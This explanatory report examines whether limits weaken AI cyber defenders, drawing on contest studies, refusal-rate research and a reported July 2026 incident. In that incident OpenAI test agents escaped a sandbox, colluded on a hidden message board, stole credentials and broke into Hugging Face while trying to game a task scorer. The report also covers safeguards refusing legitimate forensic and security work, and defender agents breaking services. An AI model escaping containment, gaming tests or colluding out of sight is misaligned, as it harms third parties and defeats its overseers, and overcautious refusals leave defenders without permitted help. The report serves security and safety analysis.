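In a capture-the-flag contest, players prove they have broken into a machine by retrieving a hidden piece of text called the flag. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches in which two AI teams attacked each other while defending themselves. The teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each match lasted 15 minutes. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its own machine, while the attacking agent knew only the address of the opponent's.

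| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patched a flaw, kept all services running and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% |

Patching was more common than breaking in, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The lead disappeared when the defender also had to keep its services running. The remaining differences could be due to chance, but 23 matches are too few to show that the sides were equal. Under the strictest standard, the results are compatible with a range from a 4-point lead for defence to a 30-point lead for attack.

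The requirement to keep services running resembles an impact limit, because it prevents the defender from switching off a vulnerable service, which is often the quickest way to protect it. A defender that must stop every intrusion is in a similar position to one protecting something irreplaceable, which can't accept an early loss and recover later.

However, these conditions only affected how the agents were scored, and the agents could still break their own services. Of the 25 teams that patched a flaw, 14 failed to keep everything running. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as remote login settings. In one match, both teams patched their machines and neither attacker got in, but disruption left the teams with 0 and 50 of the 200 points for availability. An approval rule might have prevented some of this damage, so a restricted defender could have done better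 than an unrestricted one.

The 15.2% figure also makes defence look worse than it was. It excludes machines that nobody broke into if their defenders patched nothing or interrupted a service. Counting those, 33 of the 46 machines (72%) were never broken into. Longer matches might have lowered that share, since many attacks need more than 15 minutes. People also had to redirect the agents at times. The two lead authors are affiliated with Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software they tested.

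### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, tested how well AI systems could find and repair software flaws without a live opponent. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 projects built from real open-source software. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in credit for language models. Teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them (*PatchIsland*, 2026).

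A system earned one or two points for an input that triggered a flaw, and three to six for a patch that removed the flaw and preserved the program's functions. It could also earn points for judging warnings from other security tools and for correctly grouping its findings. Late submissions earned less, and a system that submitted many wrong answers lost part of its score.

The organisers planted 70 flaws. The teams found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. Zhang and colleagues count 63 planted flaws in the scored projects, so the percentages depend partly on which projects one includes.

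The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in software written in Java and six in C. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of those in C. The software's maintainers independently found and patched one of the C flaws at the same time, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*.

Patches took 45 minutes on average. Each successful task cost about $152, but a task could be a patch, a demonstration of a flaw, a judgement on a warning or a group of findings. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or roughly $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws they patched. A single team might pay less per flaw, since several teams patched many of the same flaws, but the figure leaves out two years of engineering work.

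The ban on human contact affected the result. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to breakdowns in the other systems. One team's system stopped working when its central scheduling computer ran out of memory. Another team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software. A person checking on the systems once a day might have fixed such problems without slowing any decision the machines could make themselves.

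Unreliable patches were another problem. In two of the systems, fewer than a third of the submitted patches were correct, and the accuracy penalty dropped one team from second place to third. In an ordinary software project, a person would have to find and reject the bad patches.

All seven teams published their systems, but Chin, Kim and colleagues found in *OSS-CRS* (2026) that the systems were largely unusable outside the contest because they depended on its cloud infrastructure, which no longer exists. After adapting Team Atlanta's system to run without that infrastructure, the researchers found ten new flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects.

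### Whether the patch holds

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge tested patches against the triggering inputs that all the teams had found, but did not have an attacker study each patch and look for a way around it. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) compared attack and repair on 209 publicly known flaws, then had an attacker study each patch for a separate set of flaws in five software environments and look for a way around it. The table gives the results for the known flaws.

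| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex's lead in repair could be due to chance. GPT-5.5, in the same agent software, succeeded at 40 more attacks but only three more repairs. If that pattern held for other models, better AI would help attackers more than defenders on flaws of this kind, but two models are too few to establish a trend. In the five environments without public solutions, average scores were higher for repair in two and for attack in three.

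When the contest continued after the first patch, the attacker could read the defender's changes before trying again, and it won 115 of 117 rounds. This result overstates the attacker's success because a patch that broke the program also counted as a win. The rounds also came from continuing sessions, so one persistent weakness could affect many of them.

A separate set of tests had less extreme results. After a defender stopped the original exploit, another exploit worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. Some of those intervals covered unfinished repairs, so the rate for final patches could be lower.

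The defending agents also judged their own work poorly. In the environments without public solutions, 9 of the 12 repairs that agents reported as complete received less than full marks from the external tests. A human who approved patches based only on the agent's report would miss these failures. Running independent tests before approval would catch more of them, and would often be worth the delay if the organisation could disconnect the vulnerable service during testing.

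### Advantages outside the contest

Real defenders have advantages that contests often reduce. They can read their own source code, look for flaws before an attacker arrives, and change passwords or network connections at any time. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using advanced models to search a test version of their own research platform for flaws, and they found and fixed several real problems. Some AI companies add to this head start by giving defenders early access to stronger models.

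*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an attacker needs only one unprotected route, while a defender has to secure all of them without breaking the application. A defender whose patch crashes a server has caused the harm it was supposed to prevent, while an attacker loses little from a crash and may even have been aiming for one.

Writing a patch quickly also helps little until organisations install it. An ARPA-H official said patching a vulnerability takes 491 days on average in healthcare and 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. A hospital that waits 16 months gains almost nothing if AI writes the patch in 45 minutes instead of a week. The delay can make the hospital less safe, because attackers can study the published patch to find the flaw it fixes.

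### A 32-step attack on an undefended network

AISI also tests whether AI can carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network, called a cyber range. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. Human experts would need about 20 hours to finish it, according to The Decoder.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. By May, a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI. The newer Mythos also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since a score of 6 out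 of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%.

These networks had no defenders or defensive tools, and the attacker faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI says this makes the ranges easier targets than many real networks, and its July 2026 description of them lists the same omissions. The completion rates therefore show what AI can do to a small, weak network it has already entered, but not whether it could beat a competent defender.

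A simple model suggests how much a defender might matter. Suppose the attacker would finish 60% of its attempts if left alone, and the defender has the same independent chance d of noticing it at each of the 32 steps. If the defender needs approval to stop the attack, and the attacker completes k more steps while it waits, the attacker's chance of finishing is

0.6 × (1 − d)^(32 − k).

| Steps completed while awaiting approval | Attacker finishes if d is 5% | Attacker finishes if d is 10% |
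|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2% |
| 8 | 18% | 5% |
| 16 | 26% | 11% |
| 24 | 40% | 26% |

Even a defender that notices one step in twenty cuts the attacker's success from 60% to 12% if it can respond at once. If it must wait for approval, the delay matters more against a faster attacker. A human expert who takes 20 hours spends over half an hour on each step, and so would complete less than one step during a 30-minute wait. An AI that finished in two hours would complete eight steps during the same wait. Real attacks are less regular than this, and an intruder may do serious damage before the last step.

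### Defenders with control of the network

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put AI defenders into networks like these. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a network of 30 machines for an hour, and the same model defended it. The researchers varied how much of the network the defenders could reach.

| Defence | Flags captured, out of 30 | Cost of running the defenders |
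|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | None |
| One agent on one machine | 18 to 21 | About $2 |
| 30 agents, each confined to its own machine | 0 | $63 |
| One agent with control of every machine | 0 | $1.31 |

Confining each agent to one machine made the defence more expensive but no less effective, as long as every machine had an agent. A single confined agent achieved little because the attacker could use the same flaw on neighbouring machines.

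The defenders got the two perfect scores by blocking incoming connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. This would also have kept out the network's legitimate users, so defenders who had to keep services running could not have used this method.

The same researchers tested two smaller but more realistic simulated networks, where the defender received administrator passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start. On a company network, an Opus 4.6 defender increased the time the attacker needed from about 4 hours to 12 and reduced compromised machines from 11 to 6. But it left factory passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker got in, found one of the defender's new passwords in the logs and took over the network's central accounts.

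On a second network, which represented a healthcare provider and a government agency, the defender noticed the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker compromised none of the 15 machines, although it had taken over the whole network when there was no defender.

A smaller model defending the company network did much worse. Four hours in, it disabled password login on its own computer without setting up another way to log in, and locked itself out for the rest of the exercise. A rule requiring approval for changes to the defender's own access could have prevented this with little downside, since the change wasn't urgent.

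Each model defended each of these two networks only once, so luck may have affected the results. The attackers were also noisy, despite instructions to be stealthy, which probably made the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a careful intruder.

### An experiment that varies only permissions

These experiments don't directly measure how much restrictions weaken a defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues varied which machines a defender could reach, but not whether it needed approval to act. According to *COHORT* (2026), other researchers have mostly tested AI defenders in abstract simulators or had them follow fixed scripts. No published experiment from 2026 appears to have tested a defender against an AI attacker both with and without limits on the defender's permissions.

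Such an experiment would use the same model on both sides and keep the network, tools, computing budget and head start the same in every match. The attacker would have no restrictions, and only the defender's permissions would change.

| Version | What the defender may do |
|---|---|
| Free | Take any action immediately |
| Advance permission | Take reversible actions immediately, up to a cap, and request approval for others |
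| Delay only | Take any disruptive action after a fixed wait, with approval automatic |
| Human approval | Take a disruptive action only if a person agrees, with the same average wait |
| Reversible only | Take reversible actions immediately, but never any others |

Comparing the free and delay-only versions would show how much waiting weakens the defence. Comparing automatic and human approval would show whether the reviewer's judgement improves it. A further version could add a public model's refusals, which may block some defensive work altogether.

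The researchers would need to record how far the attacker got and how long services were down, including downtime the defender caused. Otherwise, a defender could win by disconnecting everything. The researchers should also run some matches in which the attacker knows the defender's rules, because an attacker who knows that disconnections are capped can try to use them up with false alarms.

The experiment would need many more matches than the existing studies. If the attacker succeeded against 30% of free defenders and 50% of restricted ones, researchers would need about 93 matches for each version, or 465 for all five, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 23 matches that Balassone and colleagues ran cost $194 in model fees, so 465 would cost about $3,900 at the same price. Longer matches with newer models would cost more, and human reviewers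 might cost more still.

If the delay-only defender did much worse than the free one but the defender with advance permission did not, organisations could keep human approval for irreversible actions without losing much protection. If even the advance-permission defender did much worse, the restrictions would be blocking responses it needed during the attack. Human approval could also work better than complete freedom if the reviewer prevented enough lockouts and broken services to make up for the delay.

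## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

### How the agents got in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well an AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to let them install software packages but not browse the internet. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents began bypassing these controls on 8 July by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied the packages. They then took over someone else's code-testing tool and used it as a base.

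The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' access credentials in a public dataset. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in Hugging Face's processing servers and exposed some of the servers' private files, including credentials for the company's live systems. A second flaw let the agents run commands on those servers.

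They got from one server to administrator-level access on several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. Ordinary mistakes helped them. One stolen credential, used at 22:43 UTC on Saturday, gave them control of several clusters because it had far too many permissions. This detail and the daily counts below come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's later report by the IT company noze.

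| Date | Main activity | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | Escaping the sandbox and setting up an outside base | 3,779 |
| Friday 10 July | Looking for ways in | 1,135 |
| Saturday 11 July | Entering Hugging Face and spreading between clusters | 7,677 |
| Sunday 12 July | Exploring the internal network and source code | 3,892 |
| Monday 13 July | Copying data, trying to keep access, and cleaning up | 1,130 |

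These figures agree with Hugging Face's own. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. Its fuller timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to the summary that security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face's interactive replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives an exact total of 17,613, which matches the sum of the daily counts.

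The total of 17,600 actions makes the break-in look somewhat larger than it was. About 4,900 of them happened on 9 and 10 July, before the agents got inside Hugging Face, and Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 failed. However, investigators could count only the actions they recovered, so the true number may be higher.

### What the agents did with their access

The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, according to OpenAI, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain security test problems and solutions. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site or with the software it publishes.

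The defence kept losses tolerable, but largely because the attackers had a narrow aim. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's investigation, told Fortune that whenever the agent made a destructive request to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. An intruder who wanted to delete data or plant malicious code in popular models would have had more than a day of administrator-level access to try.

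### Detection came after the weekend

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from routine noise in its security alerts. The company credits this system with flagging the break-in by connecting several signals. According to noze, however, alerts from several security tools stayed at too low a priority and were not connected while the attack was running.

Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, which suggests Monday 13 July, or Sunday at the earliest. The last recorded action came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut the attackers' network access. By then the agents had been inside for about two and a half days. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents found another route whenever defenders closed one, so blocking a single account would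 not have been enough.

The delay mattered because a responder who shut the agents out late on Saturday could have prevented most of what followed. The agents used the powerful cluster credential about 39 hours before their last recorded action, and they took roughly 5,000 actions on Sunday and Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

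An AI with advance permission to disconnect servers might also have stopped the attack on Saturday, without waiting for anyone to wake up. But it would first have had to recognise that the alerts were serious, which Hugging Face's systems didn't do in time, and more freedom to act would not have fixed that.

### The blocked investigation

After detecting the break-in, Hugging Face needed to find out what the agents had done. Reading more than 17,000 log entries by hand would have been slow, and many of the commands were scrambled, so the team sent the material to leading models through their providers' commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic.

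The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which avoided the providers' filters and let them analyze the logs without sending the stolen credentials in them to another company.

With GLM-5.2, the investigators unscrambled most of the hidden commands, reconstructed the order of events and separated real damage from decoys. They also identified which credentials the agents had touched. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators recovered after working out how the agents scrambled their data.

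Hugging Face estimates that this work took hours with AI instead of the days it would have taken without it. The disclosure doesn't include an estimate of how quickly the blocked models would have finished the same job, so it's unclear how much the refusals delayed the work.

The attackers' last action was on 13 July, and Hugging Face described the completed reconstruction on 16 July. If the team started work on the full log only after the attack ended, the failed attempts, the switch to GLM-5.2 and the analysis took at most about three days in total.

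A defender with no second model could lose much more time. Suppose an AI can analyse a set of logs in eight hours and people need five days. A team that wastes four hours on refusals before switching models finishes in 12 hours, more than four days sooner than a team that has to analyse the logs manually.

### What the refusals did not delay

Some press coverage gave GLM-5.2 a larger role than Hugging Face did. The headline *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) credits the model with containing the attack, while Hugging Face credits it with the forensic analysis. The table separates the parts of the response.

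| Part of the response | Reported effect of the refusals |
|---|---|
| Detecting the break-in | None |
| Cutting the attackers' access | None |
| Closing the flaws and rebuilding servers | None |
| Replacing credentials | None, though the full list of stolen ones depended on the analysis |
| Reconstructing the attack | Blocked until the team changed models |

Credentials are the least certain case. Closing the original flaw doesn't keep out an intruder who still holds a working key that nobody knows about. Hugging Face reduced this danger by replacing the credentials it knew the agents had taken and starting a wider replacement as a precaution. The wider replacement doesn't require a complete list of the stolen credentials, but it is more work and more disruptive. A company that couldn't do it would depend much more on a fast and complete analysis.

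Analysing the full log faster could hardly have reduced the damage it records, because the log ends with the attackers' final action. Analysing part of it on Saturday might have helped, but only if someone had already known about the attack. After the attackers' access was cut, faster analysis could still have limited any later use of stolen credentials, but there is no public evidence that the delay led to such use.

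### The attackers were OpenAI's own agents

On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had instead carried out the attack while it was testing them with reduced refusals. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous security requests, to measure the most the models could do.

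OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' involvement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI received an alert about other activity on its own network. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, which helped OpenAI realise that its agents were probably the attackers.

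The August report also lists earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network, and the staff on call advised against stopping the test. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service. OpenAI took that copy of the service offline, added new protections and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face started finding new ways around the controls.

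This history weakens the idea that Hugging Face was slow because its AI had too many restrictions. OpenAI took longer than Hugging Face to notice what its own agents were doing, even though it had its most capable models and could run them without the usual refusals.

### What the outside reviewers found

Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

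Many of these agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and some joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment.

The investigators disagree about why the agents broke into Hugging Face. Both companies concluded that the agents were looking for the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them, so they needed a way to fool it. As far as the reviewers know, OpenAI had not set up that check.

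The review has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. They did not check OpenAI's own report.

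SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article, describes files that the agents stored in two public repositories. A threat-monitoring service retrieved 510 of them, covering about eight and a half hours of 11 and 12 July. With these files, that part of the attack can be checked without relying on either company's logs.

### A restricted lab as the source of the attack

The attack on Hugging Face came from a company that restricts the models it sells but had loosened those restrictions for a test. Hugging Face was an outside company, and limits on another developer's products got in its way. This nearly reverses the roles that people who worry about restricted defenders often imagine, where a careful AI company limits its models and then faces an outsider who doesn't.

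OpenAI had deliberately reduced its agents' refusals, but it had meant the sandbox to keep them off the internet, and they escaped. Stricter rules about who may use the most capable models would not have prevented the intrusion, since no outsider had obtained the research model. A stronger sandbox might have prevented it, as might stopping the tests after the June alert or the July compromise.

The safeguards that OpenAI had left out might also have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI's models attacked systems outside their task far less often when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The rate could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the records that OpenAI checked. These are the company's own results, and it designed the tests after it knew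 what had gone wrong. If they are roughly right, the same general kind of safeguard that obstructed the investigation could have prevented the attack.

### Open models for defenders, safeguards on hosted ones

In a statement that OpenAI published with its disclosure, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that the answer included "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Hugging Face also recommends that, before an incident, defenders choose and test a capable model they can run themselves, so that a provider's filters can't lock them out while they respond.

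The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because sharing open models is central to its business, but its experience does support the advice. To be useful, GLM-5.2 only had to be available and good enough at reading logs.

Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". A provider can keep filters on a powerful hosted model to make it less useful to criminals, while security teams keep another model for material that the filters reject. The incident is weak evidence for removing the filters, since Hugging Face completed its analysis with them still in place.

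The case is also weak evidence about the overall effect of open models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, including attackers, and one investigation can't show how much they gain from it. It also doesn't show how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work, because Hugging Face reported that its requests failed but not how many it made.

The advice is harder for smaller organisations to follow. Hugging Face employs AI engineers and could set up a large model during an emergency. A reader commenting on the company's disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for people without the hardware to run a large one. Another replied that four compact machines could run GLM-5.2 at a reasonable cost, but a hospital would still need someone who knew how to do it. Such an organisation might do better with a hosted model that accepts requests from investigators its provider has already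 vetted. OpenAI gave Hugging Face that kind of trusted access after the attack.

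## Refusals in a cyber defence competition, and limits that attackers can exploit

In March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face intrusion, researchers at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests, published *Defensive Refusal Bias*, a study of how often models refuse legitimate security work. They used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional hackers.

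### What the students asked and what the models refused

The three models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. Each exchange was one request and one answer. The researchers counted three kinds of answer as refusals: a flat denial, a denial softened with an explanation or a suggestion to consult a professional, and generic advice without usable details.

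A program labelled the answers and requests by searching for typical phrases, such as "I'm unable to" in an answer. It marked a request as containing attack vocabulary if it found any of eleven words, including "exploit" and "payload". It marked a request as claiming authorisation if it found phrases such as "blue team", the usual name for the defending side.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
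| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
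| Log analysis | 0% |

The study treats every refusal as a mistake because the organisers had approved the contest. But some requests would have looked suspicious to anyone. One student, for example, wanted to train competitors with a tool that would try default passwords across a network.

### Words, meaning and claims of permission

Models refused requests containing any of the eleven attack words 2.72 times as often as other requests, but few requests contained them. The published percentages imply that about 118 of the 2,390 did, and that models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals, nearly nine in ten, were of requests with none of the words, so students who avoided the whole list would still have met most of the refusals.

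The researchers then trained classifiers, programs that predict which requests a model will refuse. They scored each one by how often it ranks a refused request above an accepted one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A classifier that used attack words and claims of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, scored 0.827. Refused requests also resembled one another. On average, models had refused 32.7% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an accepted one.

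This suggests that the models had learned to avoid requests similar in meaning to harmful ones, and that much defensive work involves such requests. The comparison is slightly biased against the word list, because a word that appears in 5% of requests can't predict most refusals, even if it strongly affects those requests. Embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a post by the study's lead author, still names vocabulary as the strongest signal.

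Claims of authorisation seemed to make refusals more likely. When the researchers rewrote those requests without the claim but kept the task, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison in the table because the task stayed the same, but the fall amounts to only about ten refusals. Requests that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, but this appears to be based on only ten requests, five of which were refused.

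The researchers suggest that a claim of permission may signal that a request is sensitive, or may resemble the false claims people use to get around safeguards. Either would be a problem for autonomous defenders, because their standing instructions usually say that they are authorised security agents.

Other research found the opposite effect. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 runs in which four smaller or older models attacked a test machine after being told that the work was authorised. Whenever a model refused, it complied after one reminder of the authorisation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of three leading models refusing a request but accepting the same request with a different introduction. A stated purpose can evidently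 make a model either more or less likely to refuse, and attackers can state one as easily as defenders can.

### How far to trust the figures

To check their labelling program, the Scale AI researchers judged 200 answers by hand. The program had flagged 100 of them as refusals, while the human judges counted 70. The two agreed on 160 answers, so 35 of the flagged answers were not refusals and the program missed five refusals.

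The researchers conclude that their rates are upper bounds, but this doesn't follow. The program flagged half of the sample but only 12.2% of the full set, so flagged answers were overrepresented in the sample. If 35% of the flags in the full set were wrong and 5% of the unflagged answers were refusals, the true number of refusals would be about 294, almost the same as the reported 291.

Errors that cancel in the total can still distort comparisons between tasks. The program counted any answer containing "potentially malicious" as a refusal, and a helpful explanation of malware might easily use that phrase. The 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis may therefore be too high. Labelling errors can be much larger. An earlier draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude, which mistakenly included failures of an overloaded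 service.

The study also doesn't show whether refusals hurt the students. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but neither the results nor the appendix contains the comparison. Even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret, since stronger teams might ask for more advanced help and be refused more often. The study has only one exchange per request, so it can't show how often a student got an answer by asking again.

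### Refusals by newer models

All three models date from 2024, and some newer ones refuse far less. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports testing models on 61 sensitive but permitted security requests, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities, and 61 malicious ones. Each model worked as a coding agent and received every request ten times.

| Model | Success on permitted requests | Malicious requests refused |
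|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.82% | 89.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.82% | 89.42% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.64% | 90.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.55% | 92.37% |

Opus 5 failed on about one permitted attempt in 610. Sonnet 5 failed on about 52, though it was also the best at refusing malicious requests. The company chose the requests itself, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from the student competition.

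They also leave out the filters that Anthropic adds for customers. One filter monitors the model's internal activity and sends suspicious exchanges to a second, which helps decide whether to block them. Anthropic sets a "safety margin" that blocks some harmless requests to catch more harmful ones, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The company classes malware analysis and incident response as benign, but the filters can still block such requests if they look ambiguous, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

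Security researchers noticed how broadly Fable 5's safeguards applied as soon as it came out in June 2026. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who complained that the model rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related". Another researcher said that even asking it to write secure code set off the safeguards. These are anecdotes, but Anthropic had called the safeguards stricter than ideal. A later filter flagged harmless coding and debugging requests even more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

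Anthropic changed the limits for Opus 5. The model may search for flaws in source code, the text programmers write, but filters block it from searching compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches users. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. It reports that Opus 5's filters block significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's.

OpenAI and Google don't appear to have published comparable rates for legitimate security requests.

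### When the attacker chooses the problem

These rates show how often refusals occur when nobody is trying to cause them. An opponent who knows what a system refuses to do can create situations where the defence requires it. For example, a hospital that runs old equipment may have only the compiled version of its software, and Opus 5's standard filters would stop the hospital from using the model to look for flaws in that software. An attacker who knew this would have a reason to target such equipment.

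Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, each requiring a different response, and a safety rule forbids one of those responses. If attackers choose among the ten at random, the rule defeats the defence one time in ten. If they know about the rule, they can always use the attack that requires the forbidden response, provided it isn't much harder to carry out than the others. A low average refusal rate therefore gives little assurance against an informed opponent.

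The attacker can also try to trigger refusals so that legitimate users cannot use the system, which is a form of denial of service. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied attackers who tampered with the standard text that a user's software adds to each request, or who corrupted a model's training. In the attacker's best case, one safety filter rejected more than 97% of harmless requests. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) also lists this type of attack.

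The 97% figure applies to an attacker who knows the filter's internal workings and can already alter the user's software. The tests also used ordinary tasks such as mathematics and programming, not security work. But an attacker may need less access to disrupt an investigation, because investigators deliberately give the model whatever the intruder left behind. At Hugging Face, the attack material set off the providers' filters, though nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents intended this.

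### Human shields

Armed forces have long faced opponents who exploit their restraint. Some use human shields, placing civilians near their fighters or weapons so that an enemy who wants to spare civilians will hold back. *Rule 97. Human Shields*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross's study of customary law, prohibits this in all armed conflicts. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law distinguishes moving civilians to a military target from moving the target to civilians. An intruder who works from a hospital's servers because defenders will hesitate to disconnect them is doing something like moving the target to civilians.

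The law still binds an attacking force when its enemy uses human shields. Bouchié de Belle (2008) argues that the force must take precautions and respect proportionality even if the shields are volunteers. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with its military advantage. Some lawyers think volunteers lose their protection because they are taking part in the fighting.

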